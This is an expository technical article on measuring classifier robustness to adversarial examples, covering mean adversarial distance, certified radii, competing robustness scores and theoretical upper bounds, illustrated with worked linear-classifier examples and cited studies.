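# Measuring a classifier's robustness: average distance to misclassification and certified guarantees for individual inputs

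## Two kinds of claim about how hard a classifier is to fool

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph as "car" or "airplane". Most classifiers compute a score for each class from the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and return the class with the highest score. The inputs at which two classes tie for the top score form the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one class to the other.

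An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. By 2004, spammers were already fooling simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Biggio and colleagues framed the evasion of support vector machines and neural networks as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". The alterations can be too small to see or hear. They take little computation to find, but small ones rarely occur by chance, so high accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show that a classifier can resist them.

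There are two common ways to measure this weakness. The first describes the whole classifier, typically by the average, over many inputs, of the smallest alteration that causes a mistake. Researchers estimate this average by running attack programs. The second applies to a single input and guarantees that no alteration below a given size changes the classifier's answer there. This guarantee is called a certificate, though Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* that it is unrelated to the certificates authorities issue for products. Attacks give an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest mistake, and certificates give a lower bound.

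### Norms and threat models

Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm, the rule used to assign a single size to the change, written $\delta$. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, list four common norms: $\ell_0$ counts the coordinates that change, $\ell_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes, $\ell_2$ is straight-line length, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any one coordinate. Most robustness results use $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, and their numbers are not interchangeable. A change that shifts every coordinate by the same amount has an $\ell_2$ size $\sqrt{d}$ times its $\ell_\infty$ size, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, the factor is about 55.

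A threat model specifies which changes the attacker can make. Usually these are all changes whose norm is at most some $\epsilon$ (a norm ball), often with the extra condition that the altered input stays valid, for example that no pixel is brighter than white. Norm balls are convenient, but they can leave out changes that don't affect what a person recognizes in an image. For example, a slightly rotated photograph can differ from the original in many pixels, so a guarantee against small $\ell_\infty$ changes may not cover it.

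Chen and Liu use "threat model" more broadly, for everything an attacker can do over a model's life. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may poison the model or plant a backdoor in it, while one who arrives after training can only alter the model's inputs. The measurements discussed here all assume the second case. Chen and Liu also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only predictions, and in the hardest case only the top label. An attacker's knowledge affects which mistakes an attack finds, but it doesn't change the distance to the nearest mistake, because the decision boundary stays the same.

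### The adversarial distance, worked on a straight line

The adversarial distance of an input $x$ with true class $y$, under a classifier $f$, is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

$$r(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

The infimum is there because the classes tie on the boundary itself, and the mistake begins just past it.

For example, a classifier with two input coordinates, $a$ and $b$, might return "positive" when the score $3a + 4b - 5$ is above zero. The point (3, 4), whose true label is positive, has a score of $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker has to lower the score by 20 with the smallest possible change to the input.

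Under $\ell_2$, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. Moving one unit along this path lowers the score by $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the distance is 20/5 = 4, and the path ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. Under $\ell_\infty$, only the largest change to a single coordinate counts, so the attacker does best by lowering both coordinates equally. Lowering each by one unit reduces the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, about 2.86.

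| Norm | Cheapest way from (3, 4) to the boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | lower $b$ by 5 and leave $a$ alone | 5 |
| $\ell_2$ | lower $a$ by 2.4 and $b$ by 3.2 | 4 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | lower both by 20/7 | about 2.86 |

In general, the $\ell_p$ distance for a linear score $w \cdot x + c$ is $|w \cdot x + c| / \|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The denominator is the most that a change of $\ell_p$ size 1 can change the score. Limits on legitimate inputs can increase the distance. If neither coordinate may go below zero, the $\ell_1$ change in the table is not allowed, because it ends at $b = -1$. The attacker can then reduce the score by only 16 points by lowering $b$ and must remove the other 4 by lowering $a$ by 4/3, for a total distance of about 5.33.

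Deep networks have curved, many-sided boundaries and no such formula. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Katz and colleagues that even deciding whether a mistake exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit. Researchers therefore rely on bounds.

The average distance depends on how we treat inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, set the distance to 0 for these inputs, as does the definition above. Siedel and colleagues instead use the smallest change that alters the predicted class, whatever the true class is. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs. But if the true class of (3, 4) were negative, its distance would be 0 under the first definition and 4 under the second. The second definition therefore gives a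 classifier a higher average when its misclassified inputs are farther from the decision boundary.

### Bounds from below and from above

For a correctly classified input, with one classifier, one norm and one threat model throughout:

$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; \text{size of any successful attack}$$

The right-hand side holds because a successful attack finds a mistake, and the nearest mistake cannot be further away than that one, however poor the attack. The left-hand side holds because a certificate rules out every mistake inside its radius, so the largest possible radius is the distance to the boundary.

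Suppose an attacker starts at (3, 4), lowers $b$ in whole steps and checks the answer each time. At $b = -1$ the score is zero, and at $b = -2$ it is −4, so the attack succeeds with an $\ell_2$ size of 6. Suppose a defender knows only that no change with $\ell_\infty$ size below 2.86 flips the answer. The largest change to any one coordinate never exceeds the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change, so the same guarantee covers every change of $\ell_2$ length below 2.86. Together, the two results show that $r(x)$ lies between 2.86 and 6, but they don't determine its exact value, which is 4.

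The defender could do better with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For this score the constant is 5 in $\ell_2$, so the certificate is 20/5 = 4, which leaves no gap. If the only known bound on the constant were 10, the certificate would shrink to 2 even though the classifier had not changed. Deep networks usually have this problem because the easily computed bound on a network's constant is the product of its layers' constants, which Brau and colleagues note is typically far too pessimistic.

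We learn much less from a failed attack or proof than from a successful one. An attacker who searches only along $a$, with a budget of 5, reaches (−2, 4), where the score is still 5, and gives up, even though a mistake lies just beyond distance 4 in another direction. A failed attack therefore gives no lower bound on $r(x)$. Chen and Liu describe the practical result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which many defences looked successful until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Similarly, a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove robustness guarantees, may return "unknown" even when no mistake is near.

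The inequality's conditions are easy to overlook in practice. At (3, 4), an $\ell_2$ certificate of 4 and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 2.9 are both correct, even though the attack is smaller than the certificate, because they use different norms. Some figures that papers report as lower bounds are also only estimates. CLEVER, a popular score that samples gradients around an input and extrapolates to their maximum, comes with no guarantee, as Siedel and colleagues note, so it can't be relied on as the lower bound in the inequality.

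### Constant is not the same as correct

A certificate establishes that the prediction stays the same throughout a region, but not that the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate only guarantees that it remains confidently wrong nearby. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the truth at the moment of use, and they know of no method that comes close to providing it. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, avoids this problem by counting only test inputs whose labels are known, whose predictions match those labels, and whose certificates reach the chosen $\epsilon$.

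The same ambiguity applies to training. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, point out that some training penalties meant to encourage robustness compare the network's output with the true label. A network that is perfectly stable around an input but wrong there is then penalized for lacking robustness, even though its actual problem is accuracy. They would instead compare the output on the altered input with the output on the original. This sensibly separates robustness from accuracy in training, but anyone reading a certificate must still check the label separately.

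Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates will cover only tiny perturbations if its boundary runs close to the data.

A large radius is also not always desirable. Giraudon and colleagues argue that even a perfect classifier divides the input space into regions, and that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a border between them. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only a classifier that always gives the same answer has a positive lower bound on this distance at every input.

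### What "data-independent" can mean

Whole-classifier scores are sometimes called "data-independent" or "global", which suggests that they avoid the limits of measuring a single test input. These terms refer to at least three different properties.

The weakest is that the score doesn't belong to any single input. The mean adversarial distance has this property because it averages $r(x)$ over inputs from the task's data and assigns the result to the classifier. *GREAT Score* (2023) cites earlier work that defines global robustness as the average certified radius over a test set, but instead uses an average over the whole data distribution, which it approximates with a generative model (a model that produces new, realistic inputs).

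A stronger property is that a robustness score stays the same whichever inputs one computes it on. Giraudon and colleagues call this subset independence and show that the average distance lacks it. For the linear classifier, the point (3, 4) lies at $\ell_2$ distance 4 from the boundary, while (1, 0.75), where the classifier's score is 1, lies at distance 0.2. A sample with equal numbers of inputs like each has a mean distance of 2.1. If nine in ten resemble (3, 4), the mean is 3.62. The minimum distance over a sample also lacks subset independence, since removing the input closest to the boundary can change it.

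The average distance measured on a sample estimates the mean over the full data distribution. For a given distribution, that mean is fixed, and a larger sample will estimate it more closely, provided the sample is random. Giraudon and colleagues worry about validation sets that lean towards easy or hard inputs, and nobody knows in advance which inputs lie near the boundary. The mean can also change if the data distribution changes.

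Their remedy divides each distance by a measure of how easy the input is, computed from the classifier's loss. For two-class logistic regression, the cancellation is exact on correctly classified inputs. If the score above came from such a model, (3, 4) would contribute 4/20 and (1, 0.75) would contribute 0.2/1, both equal to 0.2. Misclassified inputs still contribute 0, so the result depends on the sample's accuracy. For deep networks, the cancellation is approximate and is supported by experiments.

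The strongest property is that the score or guarantee uses no data. A global Lipschitz constant has this property, because the figure of 5 follows from the weights 3 and 4 alone. But the constant alone does not measure robustness, since multiplying the classifier's whole score by 10 raises the constant to 50 without moving the boundary or changing any distance to it. The constant gives a guarantee only when combined with the score at a particular input. Calculating it well for large networks also takes a lot of computation, which *GREAT Score* gives as a reason to avoid it.

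Other data-free claims cover every possible input at once. Only a constant classifier could satisfy them while giving every input an ordinary class, so the classifier must be allowed to abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a special answer, $\bot$, for "no reliable prediction", and requires that no two points within $\epsilon$ of each other receive different ordinary classes. The linear classifier meets this requirement for an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon = 1$ if it abstains whenever its score is between −2.5 and 2.5. Two inputs with opposite ordinary answers then differ by more than 5 in score, so they must lie more than 1 apart. A classifier that always abstains also passes, so the property means little without an accuracy figure. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which studies classifiers built from decision trees, argues that the property cannot be used to check existing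 models that never learned to abstain. It offers a "data-independent stability analysis" that can add the abstentions afterwards.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires that a given perturbation not change the network's answer, but only on inputs where the network is confident enough. This requirement is demanding because it covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful inputs, and a violation may occur at an input no user would ever supply. There is no agreed definition of robustness, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that the field still needs one.

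The usual average of adversarial distances must be computed from data, and it changes with the sample. It is data-independent only in the weak sense that it does not describe any single input.

### Who asks for the evidence

Standards bodies and legislators both ask for evidence of robustness. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish a series on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. It describes three kinds of method: statistical methods check measured performance on specified datasets against a target, formal methods check whether a property is provable over a whole domain, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. According to the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial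 intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes formal analysis, which may end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Siedel and colleagues interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as including resistance to adversarial inputs. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Following the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products in Annex I.

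## How a score for a whole classifier is defined

A score for a whole classifier combines its adversarial distances, one per input, into a single number. Any such score loses some information about the distances, so two reasonable scores can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

For example, suppose classifiers A and B both get the same ten inputs right. A has a distance of 0.01 on five of them and 0.20 on the other five, while B has a distance of 0.06 on all ten. Assume these distances are exact, although attacks on real networks only give upper bounds.

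### Scores built from the same distances

The mean adversarial distance, $\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$, is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.20)/10 = 0.105 for A and 0.06 for B, so A is almost twice as robust as B by this score.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an attack that estimates these distances for large networks. Their score divides each distance by the size of its input before averaging:

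$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i)}{\|x_i\|_2}$$

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give a value of 0.003 for both VGG-16 and VGG-19, two deep networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. This means that, on average, a change with 0.3% of the image's length $\|x\|$ was enough to flip the label. Dividing by length makes datasets with different image sizes easier to compare, but it also makes the score depend on which pixel value is set to zero. For example, subtracting the average image from every input, a common preparation step, changes $\|x\|$ without changing any distance.

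The worst-case score is the smallest distance in the sample, 0.01 for A and 0.06 for B. Adding inputs to the sample can lower this score but not raise it, and a single misclassified input brings it to 0.

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) define two scores that depend on a chosen $\epsilon$. One is the adversarial frequency, the share of inputs with a mistake within distance $\epsilon$, or $P(r(x) \le \epsilon)$, which equals one minus the robust accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.03$ it is 50% for A and 0 for B. At $\epsilon = 0.10$ it is still 50% for A but 100% for B, so which classifier scores better depends on $\epsilon$.

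The adversarial severity is the average distance among the inputs that fail within $\epsilon$, or $\mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid r(x) \le \epsilon]$. At $\epsilon = 0.10$ it is 0.01 for A and 0.06 for B. The name is confusing because a small number means the failures are severe. Bastani and colleagues call a network's adversarial severity "high" when the number is low, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* keeps this wording. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the same term for the plain mean distance, without $\epsilon$. The two definitions are the same only when $\epsilon$ is at least as large as every distance.

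Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time. They use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Severity alone can be misleading. Suppose two inputs fail within $\epsilon = 0.03$, at distances of 0.01 and 0.02, for an average of 0.015. If retraining increases the second distance to 0.05, that input drops out of the average, which falls to 0.01, a worse severity score even though the network has improved.

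In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025) fix the share of failures instead of the size of the change. Their robustness margin is the $\sigma$-quantile of the distances, where $\sigma$ is the share of failures the user can tolerate. At $\sigma = 5\%$, the margin is 0.01 for A and 0.06 for B.

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adversarial distance | 0.105 | 0.06 | A |
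| Worst case | 0.01 | 0.06 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.03 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.10 | 50% | 0% | A |
| Adversarial severity at 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | B |
| Robustness margin, $\sigma$ = 5% | 0.01 | 0.06 | B |

### The mean as an area under a curve

Robust accuracy at every $\epsilon$ determines the mean distance exactly. For a single input, imagine raising $\epsilon$ from zero and recording a 1 while the input is still safe and a 0 afterwards. The record stays at 1 until $\epsilon$ reaches $r(x)$, so the area under it is $r(x)$:

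$$r(x) = \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[r(x) > \epsilon]\, d\epsilon$$

Averaging both sides over inputs turns the 1s and 0s into the share of inputs that are still safe at $\epsilon$. That share is the robust accuracy, apart from inputs whose distance is exactly $\epsilon$, which don't affect the area. So:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \int_0^\infty P(r(x) > \epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \int_0^\infty \text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

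A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.01 and at 50% from there to 0.20, for an area of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.105. B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.06 and then drops to zero, for an area of 0.06. The area between the curves is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in B's favor from 0.01 to 0.06, and 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 in A's favor from 0.06 to 0.20. A's higher mean therefore comes entirely from changes larger than 0.06.

Whether that should count depends on the threat model. The mean gives equal weight to every $\epsilon$, including sizes at which a person would notice the change or no longer recognize the object. If no realistic attacker could make changes larger than 0.10, only the area up to 0.10 would matter. That area is 0.055 for A and 0.06 for B, so B would score higher.

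The identity also extends the bounds on each input's distance to the mean distance. Attacked accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy at every $\epsilon$, so the area under the attacked-accuracy curve is an upper bound on the mean distance over the same inputs. The area under the certified-accuracy curve is a lower bound.

Some scores use only part of the area. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, argue that a classifier is useless once its accuracy falls below some threshold $\tau$, so they count only the area up to that point. They suggest default thresholds that depend on the number of classes, such as 75% for two classes and 25% for ten. With the two-class default, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.06. With the ten-class default, A scores 0.105 and B still scores 0.06, although the distances are the same.

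McCoppin and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Other researchers had trained these networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. With $\tau$ at 70%, the network trained against $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.5 scored higher than those trained against larger changes. Training against larger changes had lowered accuracy on small changes and raised it on large ones, where it was still below 70%. McCoppin and colleagues say that a score counting the whole area above chance would instead favour the networks trained against larger changes.

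### Inputs the classifier already gets wrong

Most published means depend on how misclassified inputs are treated, a choice that the ten-input example avoids. Giraudon and colleagues count a misclassified input as having distance 0, while Kielhöfer and colleagues leave it out. If a classifier gets a share $\alpha$ of its inputs right, and those inputs have a mean distance of $m$, the first convention gives $\alpha m$ and the second gives $m$.

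Whether misclassified inputs are left out of the mean or counted as distance 0 can change how classifiers rank. Suppose one classifier gets 80% of inputs right with a mean distance of 0.10 on those inputs, and another gets 95% right with a mean distance of 0.09. The first scores higher if errors are left out (0.10 versus 0.09), but the second scores higher if errors count as 0 (0.0855 versus 0.080).

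A worse problem with leaving errors out is that a classifier's score can rise when it makes more mistakes. If nine inputs lie at a distance of 0.10 and one lies at 0.01, the mean is 0.091. If the boundary then shifts slightly so that the closest input becomes an error and the other distances stay the same, the mean over correct inputs rises to 0.10. With errors counted as 0, it falls to 0.09. Researchers who leave errors out may also compare two networks on different images, as Kielhöfer and colleagues note of their own experiments.

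But counting errors as 0 mixes accuracy into the robustness score, so a reader can't tell a fragile classifier from an inaccurate one. The simplest fix is to report the accuracy next to the mean, so that readers can compute either version of the mean from the other.

### How many inputs a reliable ranking takes

Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that their parameter $\sigma$ is easier to choose than $\epsilon$, because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. This is probably true, but choosing $\sigma$ only postpones deciding which changes matter, because someone still has to judge whether a margin of 0.06 is large enough for the application.

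A clearer advantage of the margin is that it comes with confidence intervals, which Kielhöfer and colleagues construct in two ways. One method sorts the measured distances and uses the binomial distribution to pick two ranks that should enclose the true quantile. With 100 inputs and $\sigma = 5\%$, a 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. The other method assumes that the distances are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and calculates the interval from the mean and spread of those logarithms. This assumption comes from earlier measurements by Bosman and colleagues.

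An experiment compared the log-normal and sorting methods on three networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using $\ell_\infty$ distances measured for 1,000 images with a complete verifier. Samples of 10 to 850 distances were then drawn, 1,000 times for each sample size, to check how often the intervals of two networks separated in the right order. The log-normal method needed about 100 inputs to identify the more robust network reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. Both methods usually gave overlapping intervals when there were too few inputs, and rarely picked the wrong network.

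The exception was the sorting method with fewer than 20 inputs, which often rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust. Such small samples are unreliable because they can easily contain no distances below the true 5% quantile. With 20 inputs, the chance of this is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Even the smallest distance in the sample is then above the true quantile, so the whole interval is too high.

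The log-normal method's saving in inputs depends on the distances being roughly log-normal. A's distances form two clumps, and a log-normal distribution fitted to them has its 5% quantile near 0.004, below A's smallest distance of 0.01. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested only three networks, one dataset and one value of $\sigma$, so the figures of 100 and 200 are best read as rough guides. They also recommend adding inputs until the two intervals separate, but their experiment assessed each sample size on its own. Checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the intervals of two equally robust networks will separate by chance.

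The scores also disagree on real data for two of their networks. In an earlier study by Bosman and colleagues, one had the largest average distance and the other had the largest minimum distance. At $\sigma = 5\%$, the two networks had equal robustness margins.

### Weighting distances by difficulty

Larger samples don't help if the sample is biased, which is why Giraudon and colleagues want a score with subset independence. They list two other requirements for an ideal score:

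- Monotony: if two classifiers are equally accurate and every correctly classified point is farther from the first one's boundary, the first one's score is at least as high.
- Separability: if every correctly classified point lies on the boundary, the score is 0.

The mean and the worst case meet both of these.

Their remedy, weighting each distance by the input's difficulty, comes from two-class logistic regression. This model computes a score $s = \beta \cdot x + \beta_0$, which we can take to be positive when it favours the true class, and gives the true class a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The usual training loss is $\ell = -\log p$. Solving for the score gives

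$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1) = g(\ell)$$

so the loss at an input determines its score. The boundary is a straight line or plane, so the $\ell_2$ distance of a correctly classified input is $r = s/\|\beta\|_2$. Dividing by $g(\ell)$ removes everything that depends on the input:

$$\frac{r(x)}{g(\ell(x))} = \frac{1}{\|\beta\|_2}$$

The difficulty-weighted score is the average of this ratio over the sample, with misclassified inputs contributing 0. For logistic regression it equals $\alpha/\|\beta\|_2$, where $\alpha$ is the accuracy on the sample. Giraudon and colleagues claim that $r$ also grows roughly in proportion to $g(\ell)$ in deep networks, so that the score estimates the slope of the line relating $r$ to $g(\ell)$.

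They checked this on 100 MNIST images with a logistic regression for all ten digits, where a straight line explained 93% of the variation in distance. LeNet5, a small network, showed a similar pattern on MNIST, as did the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, apart from some outliers. They then split 100 images into the 50 with the lowest loss and the 50 with the highest, and divided the difference between the two halves' scores by their sum. For the mean distance, the result was 0.38 for LeNet5 and 0.44 for ResNet18, which means the low-loss half scored more than twice as high as the high-loss half. For the weighted score, it was 0.08 and 0.12, so the weighting removed most of the dependence on the sample.

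However, the experiments estimated the distances by random search rather than with a strong attack. The search tried up to 5,000 random directions at a fixed size and halved the size whenever one of them changed the label. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial change to change the label, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the best of 5,000 random directions would overstate a linear classifier's distance about fifteenfold. The experiments therefore show that loss predicts how much random noise a network tolerates, which is weaker evidence about its adversarial distance.

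The derivation also stops holding in several places. With more than two classes, a classifier can be right while giving the true class a probability below one half. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then $g(\ell) = \log(0.4/0.6)$, about −0.41, and a correctly classified input with a positive distance *lowers* the score. If the true class has a probability just above one half, $g(\ell)$ is close to 0 and that one input can dominate the average. Even for a linear model with $K$ classes whose weight vectors are all equally far apart, the distance is only known to lie between $g(\ell)$ and $g(\ell) + \log(K-1)$, each divided by the norm of the difference between two weight vectors. (The proof of Giraudon and colleagues leads to this order, but their statement of the result has the two ends reversed.)

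A more basic problem is that the score changes with the classifier's confidence. Like the Lipschitz constant, it depends on the scale of the classifier's parameters. Multiplying all the parameters of a logistic regression by 10 changes no prediction or distance, but it raises $g(\ell)$ tenfold and cuts the score to a tenth. A classifier with slightly larger distances and much higher confidence would therefore score lower, which violates monotony. Giraudon and colleagues' claim that their score is monotone whatever weights it uses is true for fixed weights, but theirs depend on the classifier's loss.

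The weighting can affect comparisons between networks. In one experiment on 60 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the mean distance from 2.4 to 7.1, about threefold, and the weighted score from 0.25 to 1.49, about sixfold. If the adversarially trained network was also less confident, part of the sixfold increase would come from its lower confidence rather than from greater distance.

Finally, they describe the score as the expected distance over inputs sampled with probability proportional to $1/g(\ell)$. That expectation is a different quantity, because the weights $1/g(\ell)$ must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example with inputs like (3, 4) and (1, 0.75), the average of $r/g$ was 0.2 for any mixture of the two, but the expectation depends on the mixture. It is about 0.38 for equal numbers of each and 1.38 if nine in ten inputs are like (3, 4).

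### Upper limits on the mean distance

A mean distance of 0.06 is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could be. Several theorems give an upper limit that depends on the task but not on the classifier's training.

The simplest one, from Fawzi and colleagues, covers linear classifiers with two classes. Like Siedel and colleagues, they ignore the true label when they measure distances. The result is never smaller than a distance that counts errors as 0, so their upper bounds hold for both definitions. Suppose the two classes are equally common, no input has a norm above $M$, and the classifier returns the sign of $w \cdot x$. Write $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the average inputs of the two classes and $R$ for the error rate. Then

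$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_+ - m_-\|_2 + 2MR$$

The proof starts with a classifier that makes no errors, so $|w \cdot x|$ equals $w \cdot x$ on the positive class and $-w \cdot x$ on the negative class. Averaging gives half the gap between the class averages along the direction of $w$, which is at most half the full gap. Each error has the opposite sign and adds at most $2M$. So if the two class averages are close together, an accurate linear classifier must have a small mean distance.

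Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images of $d$ pixels that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are brighter by a tiny amount $a$ per pixel, and those with horizontal lines are darker by $a$. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but no error-free linear classifier can have a mean distance above $\sqrt{d}\,a$. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with $a = 0.05$, the limit is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that multiplies neighbouring pixels can also separate the classes perfectly, by detecting the direction of the line, and its mean distance is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, for any $a$.

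Their general result requires that the distance from $x$ to the boundary be at most $\tau |f(x)|^{\gamma}$ for some constants $\tau$ and $\gamma$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. For quadratic classifiers $f(x) = x^{\top} A x$, this leads to

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] \le 2\sqrt{K\,\|p_+ C_+ - p_- C_-\|_* + 2MKR}$$

Here $p_\pm$ are the shares of the two classes, $C_\pm$ are their matrices of average products between coordinates, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. $K$ limits how far the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of $A$ can differ in size. One step of the proof uses $M$ where $M^2$ belongs, so the formula holds as written only if $M \le 1$. This doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which scale every image to length 1.

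When telling handwritten 4s from 5s, a linear support vector machine had a measured mean distance to misclassification of 0.08. The most flexible model reached 0.32 with fewer errors, which agrees with the idea that flexible classifiers can be more robust. For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72. When telling airplanes from cars, however, every model had a measured mean distance between 0.03 and 0.06, and the quadratic model (0.03) did slightly worse than the linear one (0.04).

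The bounds are also loose there. The gap between class averages contributes only 0.06 to the linear limit, but the error term adds at least 0.29 because the linear model misclassified 14.5% of its training images. The quadratic limit is at least 0.87, about thirty times the measured value. The theorem therefore can't explain why these particular models are fragile. A higher limit for quadratic classifiers also doesn't show that a quadratic classifier can reach it.

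Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, removed the restriction to particular families of classifier and made assumptions about the data instead. They assume that a smooth generator $g$ produces every image from a latent vector $z$ of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times that distance.

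The argument relies on a geometric fact about normal distributions. If a set of latent vectors has probability one half, then the set of all vectors within distance $t$ of it has probability at least $\Phi(t)$, the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Any classifier with two equally common classes splits the latent vectors into two sets of probability one half, so a share of at least $2\Phi(t) - 1$ of inputs lie within latent distance $t$ of the other class, and therefore within distance $Lt$ in the image. For $t = 2$, this share is 95%.

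If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 100$ and $L = 1$, 95% of inputs have a distance of at most 2, which is a fifth of the typical length. As $d$ grows with $L$ fixed, the ratio of this distance to the typical length shrinks towards zero.

Integrating the corresponding curve, as in the area identity, gives a limit on the mean. For two equally common classes it is

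$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\,L + \delta \approx 0.80\,L + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average distance one would have to move the generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. In latent space the limit is exact for a classifier whose boundary there is flat, so no classifier can do better than a flat one under this model. The limit also falls slowly as the number of classes grows.

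An attacker may also use altered images that the generator could never produce, and a smaller change may then be enough to fool the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues show that the smallest such change is at least half as large as the smallest one restricted to generated images, provided the classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make. The original is itself a generated image, so if an input is altered by $t$, its replacement is within $t$ of the altered input and therefore within $2t$ of the original.

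To test the limits, they trained a generator with $d = 100$ on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and another on CIFAR-10. They report the robustness margin at $\sigma = 25\%$, which here is the 25% quantile of the distances relative to image length. On SVHN, the limit was 36%, and the measured values for three networks were between 0.39% and 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 10%, and the measured values were about 0.02% for two ordinarily trained networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

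The limits were therefore 25 to 500 times higher than the measured distances. These networks could be far less robust than the best possible classifier, or the limits could be too high. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their estimate of smoothness is conservative. Their latent-space results support this, because the limit there does not depend on a smoothness estimate and was only about 2.5 times the measured values on SVHN. These numerical limits apply to images from the trained generator, and to real photographs only to the extent that the generator imitates them well.

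The smoothness assumption may be wrong for natural images. A generator that uses a separate mapping for each class can jump from one class to another without passing through anything in between, in which case the argument above gives no useful bound. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) lists later work with separate bounds for such generators and for broader types of data distribution.

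## What attack experiments measure

Almost every mean adversarial distance reported for a large network is an average of the upper bounds that attack programs find. This average is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true mean only if it includes a bound for every input. Even then, the true mean may be much lower if the attack searches poorly.

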